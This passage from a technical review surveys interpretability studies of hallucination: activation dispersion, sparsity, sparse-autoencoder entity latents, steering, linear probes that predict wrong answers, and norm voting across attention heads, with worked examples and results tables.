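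At the prompt's last token, Brzezinka measured the neurons inside the feed-forward block of each layer, rather than the hidden state that the block updates. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share of the layer's squared activation is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (sum of all squared activations)

Brzezinka computed two statistics from these shares:

inverse participation ratio = sum of pᵢ²

spectral entropy = −sum of pᵢ × ln pᵢ

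The inverse participation ratio is high when a few neurons account for most of the activation, and its reciprocal gives an effective number of active neurons. Spectral entropy rises as the activation spreads out. Despite its name, it doesn't use the model's output probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the model's confidence in its output. Both statistics measure how activation is distributed, while the norm measures its overall size.

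| Activations | L2 norm | Inverse participation ratio | Spectral entropy | Effective number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 3.46 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 20 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 |

The vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same norm but very different dispersion. Multiplying (1, 1, 1, 1) by ten raises its norm from 2 to 20 but leaves both dispersion statistics unchanged.

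To keep massive activations from dominating either statistic, Brzezinka reduced every value above the 99th percentile to that level before computing the shares.

For every model and category, at least one of the two statistics separated famous from invented names with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00. Activation was more widely spread for unfamiliar names. The table shows the results for athletes, the results for semantic entropy, and the number of famous athletes for whom a model answered correctly in all five samples.

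| Model | Dispersion: famous vs. invented | Dispersion: famous vs. obscure | Semantic entropy: famous vs. invented | Famous athletes answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.778 | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.759 | 2 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.711 | 10 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.832 | 19 of 42 |

The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports a similar result from a small experiment on another model. It used a transcoder, which breaks a feed-forward block's computation into many separate features. Unknown names activated more of these features than known names in all five English pairs it compared.

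Linear probes did slightly better than dispersion on the Bielik models, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 in almost every case. But those tests compared famous names with invented ones, which are easy to tell apart. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) used questions that a model either knew or never answered correctly in eight attempts. Its probes had AUROCs of 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.89 for Gemma 4 31B. The subject's popularity alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.60, so separating these questions took more than recognising famous names.

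#### The choice of layer and direction

Each Bielik score comes from the model's best layer and whichever of the two statistics worked better. With 32 to 60 layers to choose from, some layer will separate the names fairly well by chance. To measure this, Brzezinka shuffled the labels 10,000 times and repeated the whole selection each time. The best score exceeded about 0.70 in 5% of the shuffles and never reached the real result.

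Brzezinka also chose the layer and statistic using half the names and tested them on the other half, and the average AUROC was still 0.93 to 0.97. The signal is therefore real, but choosing the layer requires labelled names. The difference was clear in some layers but not in others nearby, and no layer or statistic was best for all four models. Spectral entropy did better in the three smaller models, but in the 11B model its best score was 0.896, compared with 0.972 for the inverse participation ratio.

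The study reports the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. If unfamiliar names had higher entropy in 95% of pairs at one layer and lower entropy in 95% of pairs at another, both layers would score 0.95. Anyone building a detector has to know whether unfamiliar names have higher or lower entropy at the chosen layer, or the detector will flag the familiar names instead.

The cut-off for large activations matters too. On an earlier list of athletes, the best layer of the 1.5B model had an entropy score of 0.944 with the cut-off at the 99th percentile, the most favourable of the four settings tested. At the 95th percentile, the same layer scored 0.509, no better than chance, though another layer scored 0.910. Computing dispersion needs no labels, but a developer would need some labelled names to choose the layer and direction and to set a threshold.

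#### Unfamiliar names or unusual strings

An invented name may produce unusual activations simply because its spelling splits into unusual tokens. Token count alone separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.68 in the two smaller models and 0.61 in the larger ones. The dispersion scores had much higher AUROCs, but the difference in token count means that the two groups differed in more than familiarity.

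The comparison between famous and obscure athletes uses no invented names, and dispersion separated these groups at least as well in three of the four models. It also separated obscure from invented athletes, with scores of 0.70 to 0.82, although the models should know almost nothing about either group. Brzezinka treats this second separation as an upper limit on the effect of odd-looking names, since the models may be slightly familiar with the obscure athletes. A detector could send both groups to a search tool, but it could not reliably tell a little-known person from one who does not exist.

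The wording of the question also affected the linear probes. Probes transferred between athletes, writers and musicians with almost no loss, but a probe trained on cities, where the prompts asked "what is" instead of "who is", scored only 0.64 on athletes in the 7B model. When Brzezinka used the same neutral wording for writers and cities, probes trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities, while probes trained on cities scored 0.82 to 0.98 on writers. Brzezinka did not test how well a fixed dispersion threshold carries over between wordings.

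#### Wrong answers about famous athletes

The 1.5B model's activations separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, but under strict grading the model did not answer fully correctly about any of the 42 famous ones. Many of its answers identified the athlete correctly but added invented achievements, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Some answers were also marked wrong because they broke off at the length limit. Under more lenient grading, which allowed for cut-off answers and harmless omissions, all five answers were accepted for 6 of the 42 athletes, compared with 33 for the 11B model.

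To check whether dispersion also measures reliability, Brzezinka tested whether it separates right from wrong answers about the famous athletes at several grading thresholds. Where both groups had at least eight athletes, the better dispersion score ranged from 0.68 to 0.78. These scores are weak evidence because choosing the best layer can produce scores around 0.70 by chance, even with twice as many names. In the 11B model, dispersion scored 0.68, slightly below the 0.70 for the entropy of the first answer token, and the best layer for dispersion was one of the very first. A probe on the same model reached 0.93, but probes were inconsistent across models and thresholds.

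Semantic entropy detected errors with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. These scores are higher than those for dispersion, but they are not comparable because the tests used different athletes. The dispersion test used only the 42 famous athletes, while the semantic-entropy test used all 126, including the obscure and invented ones. A model has almost no chance of answering correctly about obscure or invented athletes, so a measure can score well on the full set just by detecting unfamiliar names. Dispersion might also have scored well on the full set.

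Dispersion depends only on the prompt, while semantic entropy reflects whether sampled answers agree. As the models grew from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, their answers about famous athletes became more consistent, with average semantic entropy falling from 0.91 to 0.26. But semantic entropy cannot detect an invented detail that a model repeats in every sample.

#### Familiarity without refusal

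The Bielik models almost never refused or hedged, despite the difference in their activations. Brzezinka had another language model classify all 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people. It labeled two answers as refusals, both from the 11B model, and one as hedged.

The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged the models from refusing. To check this, Brzezinka gave the same prompts to two Gemma 4 models, which have no special focus on Polish. The larger one, with 12 billion parameters, refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones. The prompt therefore did not prevent refusals, and Brzezinka attributes the Bielik models' behaviour to how their developers tuned them.

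Dispersion was a weaker signal in the Gemma models. Its average AUROC for separating famous from invented names was 0.83 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the larger one. Scores for cities and writers were 0.92 or higher, but those for athletes and musicians ranged from 0.66 to 0.87. Many of the famous athletes and musicians were well known mainly in Poland. The smaller Gemma model gave fully correct answers for only 3 of the 42 famous athletes, and the larger one for 7, so some of the "famous" names were probably unfamiliar to the models. The weaker scores for athletes and musicians support the idea that dispersion tracks a model's familiarity with a person rather than the person's fame.

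### Harder problems and more concentrated states

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found a pattern that seems to contradict Brzezinka's. They measured the hidden state at the last layer and last token of the prompt in Qwen2.5 and Llama models. As tasks became harder, fewer coordinates accounted for most of its squared length. Their main measure is

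Top-k energy = (sum of squares of the largest k% of coordinates) / (sum of squares of all coordinates)

For the vector (3, 1, 1, 1), the top 25% is the single coordinate 3, so its Top-25% energy is 9/12 = 0.75. A higher value means a more concentrated, or sparser, state.

Jin and colleagues increased difficulty in four ways, each of which made the final state sparser. They used harder mathematics problems, added wrong options to multiple-choice questions, supplied context that contradicted what the model had learned, and lengthened the background text. When they increased the number of options for the same multiple-choice questions from 10 to 15 and then 20, sparsity rose in nearly all 14 subjects. Extra options and background text also lengthen the prompt, so these two experiments cannot fully separate difficulty from length.

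The pattern is clear in averages but weak for individual problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems in five difficulty levels, the correlation between difficulty and sparsity in Qwen2.5-7B had an absolute value above 0.89 on every measure. These correlations were probably calculated from averages for the five levels, which cancel out most of the variation between problems. Correlations were much weaker on DeepMath-103K, which has finer difficulty scores.

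| Model and layer | Top-10% energy | Effective rank | L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, last layer | 0.130 | −0.126 | −0.076 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last layer | 0.271 | −0.135 | −0.384 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | −0.089 | 0.052 | 0.027 |

A correlation of 0.271 means difficulty accounts for about 7% of the variation in Top-10% energy. This is too little to judge a single question reliably, though the trend is statistically clear over thousands of problems. At layer 8 the correlations are weaker and have the opposite sign, so harder problems tended to have slightly more evenly spread states.

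Jin and colleagues chose worked examples for a prompt by matching their sparsity to that of the problem. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 to 76.6%, compared with 75.2% for an existing method of choosing examples, a difference of seven problems out of 500.

#### How training could produce the pattern

To find out where the pattern comes from, Jin and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial network of facts. Each fact linked two numbered entities by a numbered relation, and some facts could be derived from others by rules. This let them compare facts the model had seen in training with facts it could only derive.

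In Jin and colleagues' largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, the Top-5% energy for training examples rose from about 0.275 to 0.318 over the first 1,300 steps, then fell to about 0.278 by step 5,000 while accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model first selects a few useful features and later spreads the information for well-learned inputs over many more. Activations for unfamiliar inputs would stay sparse because they would not go through this second phase.

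The differences between familiar and unfamiliar facts were small. After 2,500 steps, the Top-10% energy was 45.7% for facts from training, 45.9% for the easier derived facts and 46.2% for the harder ones. The smaller models showed no clear trend, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the models' limited capacity.

They also prove that a simplified model can go through two such phases, but the proof does not explain the experiment well. In the proof, weight decay causes the first phase by shrinking the features, but the experiment used none. The proof also concerns the average absolute size of the coordinates, which depends on both the vector's length and how concentrated it is. It shows that this average can rise again when some examples remain difficult, but it does not show that familiar inputs end up with more evenly spread states than unfamiliar ones.

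#### A size that falls with difficulty

Jin and colleagues' closest measure to a norm test is the L1 size in the table above, which is the L1 norm of the final hidden state divided by the number of coordinates. It was smaller for harder problems, and its correlation with Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy across the difficulty levels of MATH-500 was 0.90.

Another experiment varied the text placed before questions such as one about the colour of mangoes. With a related sentence, such as one about the colour of bananas, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an average L1 norm of 5,067. The norm was 4,939 with a false sentence and 3,689 with a single random word. The drop with the random word is large, but that prompt was also shorter.

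A lower L1 norm can also mean that activation is concentrated in fewer dimensions rather than that the vector is shorter. Jin and colleagues interpret it this way, assuming that overall lengths are broadly comparable. If they used the last entry in the list of hidden states that common software returns, the final normalisation had already removed the original length, so the L1 norm would mostly reflect concentration.

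### Opposite directions in different places

Brzezinka found more evenly spread activation for unfamiliar names, while Jin and colleagues found more concentrated states for harder tasks. The choice of formula doesn't explain this difference, because Jin and colleagues' effective rank is the exponential of the entropy Brzezinka uses, divided by the number of coordinates. The two measures therefore rise and fall together for the same vector.

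The studies applied these statistics to different vectors and inputs. Brzezinka measured neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, mostly in the middle and later layers, and compared names in otherwise identical questions. Jin and colleagues measured the final hidden state and mostly compared tasks of different difficulty. Difficulty is different from unfamiliarity, since a hard mathematics problem can consist entirely of familiar words and concepts, while a question about an invented athlete is easy to understand. The reversal at layer 8 suggests that depth also matters, although the correlations there are very weak.

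Large fixed coordinates could also explain part of the difference. Brzezinka limited the largest activations, while the Top-k energy depends on them directly. Suppose a hidden state has 100 coordinates, two fixed at 10 and the other 98 of size 1. The two large ones hold 67% of the squared length. If a difficult input halves the other 98, that share rises to 89%, and the state looks sparser only because the rest of the vector has become weaker. The L1 norm falls by 42%, from 118 to 69, but the L2 norm falls by only 13%, from 17.3 to 15.0. Finding out whether this happens in the Qwen models would require measuring the large coordinates separately.

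Neither result confirms that unfamiliar inputs have smaller norms, because dispersion, Top-k energy and effective rank do not depend on a vector's length. The two patterns also make the L1 norm harder to use as a general test. The L1 norm depends on dispersion as well as length, so unfamiliar names could raise it among the neurons that Brzezinka measured, while harder tasks lower it in the final hidden state. A rule that treats every low norm as a warning would fail in at least one of these places.

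Brzezinka's result more closely resembles one from an image classifier, where Park and colleagues found that the number of active neurons detected unfamiliar pictures far better than the L1 norm did. In both cases, unfamiliar inputs activated neurons more widely. Brzezinka did not test a plain norm, but the study's code saves the models' hidden states, so researchers could compute their norms for the same athletes and compare the AUROCs.

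## Do learned directions work better than size?

Researchers can learn a direction from examples and measure how far a hidden state extends along it, rather than measuring the state's total length, or norm. These directions can separate familiar from unfamiliar names, and some predict whether an answer will be right before the model starts writing it. But the examples must be labelled, and a direction learned from one kind of question can fail on another.

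### Position along a direction

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest ways to find a direction. They gave a model thousands of questions, recorded the hidden state at the end of each question and then graded the model's answers. The direction w runs from the average hidden state for wrong answers to the average for right ones. A new hidden state h gets the score

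score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means that h lies on the "right answer" side.

Suppose the average hidden state is (4, 3) for right answers and (3, 4) for wrong ones. Then w is (1, −1) and μ is (3.5, 3.5). Both averages have a norm of 5, so no threshold on the norm can separate them, but their scores are 0.71 and −0.71. The norm still affects the score. The vector (8, 6) has the same direction as (4, 3) but twice the norm, and it scores 1.41, so a probe can also use differences in norm where they help.

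The advantage of a learned direction over the norm grows with the number of coordinates. If a hidden state has a norm of 100, moving it by 5 at right angles to itself raises the norm by only about 0.1%. But if hidden states normally vary by about 1 in that direction, the move is five times the usual variation, and a probe would detect it easily.

### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for directions that respond to whether a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, small separate networks that break a hidden state into a few parts. A sparse autoencoder first turns the hidden state into a long list of numbers, called latents, and sets every latent below a learned threshold to zero. It then rebuilds the hidden state from the rest:

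hidden state ≈ latent 1 × direction 1 + latent 2 × direction 2 + … + a constant vector

Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of active latents, so the autoencoder learns to describe each hidden state with few directions. Researchers can often tell what a direction represents from the text that activates its latent.

The entities were nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. Ferrando and colleagues labelled each entity known or unknown by asking the model for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. For every latent, they then computed

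separation score = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

A latent active on 80% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones scores 0.75, the first rate minus the second. Reversing the subtraction finds latents for known entities. To favor general signals, the ranking used each latent's lowest score across the four entity types, so a latent that worked only for basketball players would rank low. It also excluded latents active on more than 2% of random tokens.

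In Gemma 2 2B, the best latents were in the middle layers. The top unknown-entity latent activated on the invented name Wilson Brown, the film title "20 Angry Men" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The same method found similar latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of new songs that activate | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
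|---|---|---|---|
| the unknown-entity latent | 76% | 55% | 53% |
| the known-entity latent | 13% | 22% | 6% |

The latents respond in the expected direction, but in the Gemma models a detector that used only the unknown-entity latent would miss almost half of the new songs. Some of these misses may not be errors, since the training data could have contained some of the titles.

Unfamiliar names also tend to contain tokens that are hard to predict, so the latents might only reflect how predictable a token is. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text by comparing each latent's activation with the probability the model gave the token. The correlations were all below 0.07, so predictability cannot explain most of the latents' behaviour.

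#### Steering the model

To find out whether the models use these directions, Ferrando and colleagues changed the hidden state while a model was running:

new hidden state = hidden state + α × direction

The experiment used the chat versions of the models, which developers had fine-tuned to decline some questions. Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

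The autoencoders were trained on activations from the base models, before fine-tuning for chat. The base models therefore already distinguished known from unknown entities, and fine-tuning seems to have linked this distinction to refusal.

The added vectors had α between 400 and 550, about twice the norm of the hidden state. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma 2 2B normally answered Berlin. With α at 200 it declined, and at 1,100 it produced an unrelated instruction about baseball. Vectors this large could have effects that never occur in normal use. A second experiment avoids this problem by removing the unknown-entity direction from every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state. Refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

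The directions also affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2 2B, some attention heads in later layers copy facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head promotes the tokens "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. These heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased their attention to unknown names.

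### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features, which are directions similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, is active by default and pushes the model to reply that it does not have enough information. When a question mentions someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin does not activate the "known entity" features, so the model declines.

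When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Claude consistently replied that Batkin plays chess. The same failure can happen without intervention if the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. In one case, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer.

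The mechanism is only partly understood. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

The features also respond to things other than knowledge. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku played a preschool student. It said it did not know the square root of 27, although it answered correctly without the role. The role increased the activity of the "I don't know" features. A detector based on these features could therefore indicate that the model lacks a fact when it is only playing a character who would not know it.

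### Predicting success before the answer

A model can recognise a name and still answer wrongly, so researchers also train probes on whether the model's answers were right. Ferrando and colleagues found a single latent in the chat model Gemma 2B that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, after excluding refusals. In ordinary text, this latent responds to statements that something, such as the cause of a fire, is unknown or undisclosed.

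Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their direction on TriviaQA and tested it in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The direction also worked on questions about which country a city is in, when a notable person was born and which country won an Olympic event. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with classifiers given only a separate model's numerical summary of the question. The direction's AUROC was higher than the best alternative's by 0.10 to 0.22 on questions about notable people and by 0.04 to 0.15 on questions about Olympic events.

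On TriviaQA, however, one of the text classifiers did slightly better than the direction without access to the model's hidden states, so the wording and topic of a question can be enough to predict whether a model will get it wrong. The direction's advantage on new topics suggests that hidden states contain further information about the model's abilities. The direction's score also correlated strongly with "I don't know" replies, so the direction seems to capture something like confidence.

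#### Checking for prompt length

A probe that appears to detect knowledge may only be detecting a simpler property of the prompt, such as its length. Di Cicco (2026) tested for the effect of length in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. He gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B, and the model's first program passed the tests on 40% of them. He then used a linear probe to predict each result from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

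Di Cicco repeated the experiment with 50 random splits of the tasks, training on 80% and testing on the rest. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training tasks, because choosing the one that did best on the test tasks would have inflated the result. The average AUROC was 0.881. A classifier that used only the number of tokens in the prompt reached 0.657, so length alone predicted success better than chance.

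To find out how much the probe depended on length, Di Cicco estimated the value that each coordinate of the hidden state would have for a prompt of a given length and subtracted it:

adjusted coordinate = actual value − value predicted from prompt length

For example, suppose a coordinate is typically 2 + 0.01 × the number of tokens. Its predicted value for a 300-token prompt is 5, so an actual value of 5.5 gives an adjusted value of 0.5. A probe trained on the adjusted coordinates still had an AUROC of 0.842.

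| Information available to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state, adjusted for prompt length | 0.842 |
| Prompt length only | 0.657 |

Prompt length therefore explains only a small part of the probe's success. The adjustment removes only linear relationships with length, but more flexible classifiers that used length alone scored no higher than 0.657.

The words in the prompt could be a more important confound. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared linear probes with a word-count classifier that gave more weight to rare words, using LiveCodeBench, the source of Di Cicco's tasks. For three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the word-count classifier had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, close to the probes' 0.81 to 0.91. Prompt length alone reached only 0.59 to 0.64. Much of what a probe learns about programming tasks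 may therefore be available from their wording, and Di Cicco's adjustment does not remove the effect of wording.

Probes had a clearer advantage on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the word-count classifier. But for the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompt length predicted single-attempt answers better than the linear probe did, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.68.

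A probe could also be detecting that a problem is hard for everyone, not just for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with competition problems that had difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes predicted these ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success rates with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. Still, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's success predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did, so the hidden state contains some information specific to the model.

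Success became harder to predict when the model reasoned for longer before answering. When GPT-OSS-20B went from its low to its high reasoning setting, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One likely reason is that success at the high setting depends more on reasoning that happens after the probe reads the hidden state. But a more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at that setting, so the hidden state contained at least some information that a single direction could not capture.

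### What happens on new subjects

Probes can learn from few examples. In tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, 160 labelled questions gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. But even with the full set, the direction learned from trivia performed close to chance on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The direction transferred to simple sums such as 5 plus 2, so the difficulty may lie in problems that take several steps.

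Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, tested transfer on longer texts. They had models write about people, books, cities and other subjects, then split the texts into factual claims and labelled each correct or incorrect. The probes used hidden states from text the model had already written, so the probes did not have to predict success in advance. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen-3-8B on the biographies that supplied the training claims and on eight other sets of texts.

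| Score | Training labels | Biographies | Average of the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 64 biography claims | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last hidden state | 128 biography claims | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Probe on the last hidden state | 256 biography claims | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Output entropy | none | 0.67 | 0.68 |

With 256 labels, the probe was clearly better than entropy on biographies but worse on the other texts. Going from 64 to 256 labels raised its AUROC by 0.13 on biographies but by only 0.04 elsewhere, so most of what it learned from the extra labels was specific to the training set.

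One of the other sets also consisted of biographies, but the probe's AUROC there was only 0.65, so a change of subject cannot explain the drop. The labels may be part of the cause, because Srey and colleagues checked the original biography claims against reference texts but did not do this for the other sets. Also, 33% of the claims were correct in the original set, compared with 67% in the second.

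The probe did no better against entropy in other models. In Gemma-3-12B, its AUROC was higher than entropy's on the original biographies (0.74 against 0.69) but slightly lower on the other sets (0.59 against 0.61). In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy had the higher AUROC on every set, including the original biographies (0.76 against 0.66).

Probes did much better when the training and test questions came from the same source. Across seven standard question sets and five models, a linear probe on the last hidden state averaged an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for entropy. In Qwen-3-8B, probes tested on a different question set from the one used in training averaged 0.79 when the format stayed the same, such as a science quiz after training on trivia, but 0.60 when the format changed, for instance from open questions to multiple choice.

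This helps explain why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found better transfer. Their training questions covered many topics, and most of their test sets also asked for short facts. Brzezinka's probes on the Bielik models were similarly sensitive to changes in a question's wording. But varied training data did not solve the problem for longer texts. When Srey and colleagues trained one probe on all seven question sets, with about 7,000 labelled answers, its average AUROC on the eight sets of texts was only 0.58.

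Probes trained on other inputs from the same data transferred better. Srey and colleagues trained one on the ten highest token probabilities at each layer, which they computed by applying the model's unembedding to the intermediate hidden states. It averaged 0.69 on the eight sets, about the same as entropy. However, its inputs include the model's output probabilities, so it still uses the model's confidence. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, probably because they learned more details of their training data.

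The quality of the labels mattered too. Srey and colleagues compared automatic labels with a person's judgement on 100 answers from a science quiz. Labels based on word overlap with the reference answer matched the person's judgement 55% of the time, compared with 94% for labels from another language model. Probes trained on the language model's labels had the highest AUROCs. A developer therefore needs reliable labels to train a probe for a new subject, whereas entropy can rank answers without any.

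None of these studies compared a probe with a plain norm on the same questions. Srey and colleagues came closest by testing a score that combines how far the hidden state moves between layers with how much it changes direction. Its average AUROC on the seven question sets was 0.55, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the last hidden state. The score divides each movement by the total movement across all layers, so the result does not show how well the raw norm would have done.

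## Can these signals predict a wrong answer?

Even a perfect familiarity signal would miss some errors and raise some false alarms, because a model can be wrong about a famous person and right about an obscure one. In the Bielik models, for instance, dispersion was much better at detecting invented athletes than wrong answers about famous ones. How much this matters depends on how many errors concern familiar things and whether another signal in the network can detect them.

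### Errors that look like recall

Cheang and colleagues used Wikidata to write unfinished sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. The base versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed them, always choosing the most probable next token. The researchers called a wrong answer an associated error if blocking attention to the name changed the model's predictions more than it did, on average, for correct answers. They called the other wrong answers unassociated errors.

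| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

The cut-off is a choice. It is an average over correct answers, so some correct answers fall below it, and an error labelled "unassociated" can depend on the name as much as those answers do.

Associated errors resemble correct answers because the model produces both by the same steps. Early layers add information about a person to the hidden states of their name. Attention in the middle layers carries some of that information to the last token, and later layers turn it into an answer. If the model says that Obama was born in Chicago, it has followed these steps as usual but retrieved a city associated with him that isn't his birthplace.

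The labels already depend on attention to the name, so a difference in attention between the two kinds of error proves little. Cheang and colleagues therefore also corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token. This changed the predictions strongly for correct answers and associated errors, but much less for unassociated errors.

The norms follow the same pattern. The name's hidden states had slightly smaller norms only for unassociated errors. The researchers also measured the norm of the vector that attention carries from the name to the last token, which should show differences more clearly because it is an update rather than a whole hidden state. This norm was smaller for unassociated errors, but large for both associated errors and correct answers.

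Some of the difference in the name's norm may come from the tokens that make up obscure names rather than from missing facts. In the first version of the study, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025), the norm for unassociated errors was already 4% lower at the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to process the name.

At the last token, the hidden states of unassociated errors resemble one another more than those of correct answers or associated errors do. Cheang and colleagues computed the average cosine similarity between hidden states within each group. It was about 0.9 for every group in the early layers, where the prompts' shared wording dominates. By layer 25 of LLaMA-3-8B, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to 0.5 for unassociated errors. When little information about the person reaches the last token,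 the shared wording continues to dominate the hidden state, and a probe can learn to recognise such states.

To compare detectors, they trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested it on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROCs on LLaMA-3-8B for the probes and for three scores that don't use hidden states.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
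|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Output probability does no better than chance on associated errors, so this weakness is not limited to signals that ignore the model's confidence. A strong association concentrates probability on one answer, whether or not it is right. It also makes the model repeat that answer, which makes methods that sample several answers less effective.

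The probe on the last token still reached an AUROC of 0.69 for associated errors, and 0.63 in Mistral, so the hidden states do contain some trace of these mistakes. The first version of the study concluded that models do not encode truthfulness in their internal states. The revised version claims only that hidden states mainly reflect recall, which fits these scores better. Both versions cover only short completions by two fairly small base models, and a probe trained on more varied errors might find more. Simply mixing the two kinds of error did not help, as it lowered the AUROC for unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

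### Letting attention heads vote

Norms have predicted correctness well in one setting, where the model chooses between given answers. *NoVo* (Ho, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Norm Voting to the model's attention heads, which work in parallel and each gather information from earlier tokens into a separate vector. The method uses the L2 norm of that vector at the last token.

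The norm of an attention head's output depends on what the head reads and how it divides its attention. This norm directly affects later computation because a longer output contributes more to the hidden state, whereas normalisation removes the length of the hidden state itself.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take 30 multiple-choice questions with known answers, attach each option to its question and run the model on every resulting text.
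2. Record the norm of every head at the last token of each text.
3. For each head, count how often the option with the largest norm is correct and how often the one with the smallest norm is. Keep whichever rule does better.
4. Keep only the heads whose accuracy reaches the 85th percentile.
5. On a new question, let each remaining head vote for an option by its own rule, and choose the option with the most votes.

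Ho and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They selected the heads using 30 questions from ARC-Easy, a science quiz, so they needed no TruthfulQA answers to set up the method. Their baseline was the usual approach of picking the option to which the model assigns the highest probability.

| Model | Most probable option | Norm Voting |
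|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.5% | 69.2% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 34.3% | 70.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 34.6% | 69.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 53.9% | 78.1% |

Mistral's accuracy stayed between 77% and 81% over 200 random selections of questions, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice. Results on other benchmarks were more mixed. Mistral's accuracy rose from 32% to 66% on QASC, a science test, but fell from 75% to 63% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text.

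When Ho and colleagues made every voting head vote for the answer with the largest norm, Mistral scored 72.6% on TruthfulQA. It scored 76.7% when every head voted for the answer with the smallest norm. A true answer thus raises the output norm of some heads and lowers that of others, so a low norm is not a general sign of error, even among these heads.

The choice of vector matters too. Norms taken inside the feed-forward blocks gave only 47% to 48%, worse than picking the most probable option. Norms taken after the model had combined the heads gave 60%. Ho and colleagues suggest that this step mixes informative heads with uninformative ones. They did not test the norm of the hidden state, which mixes even more.

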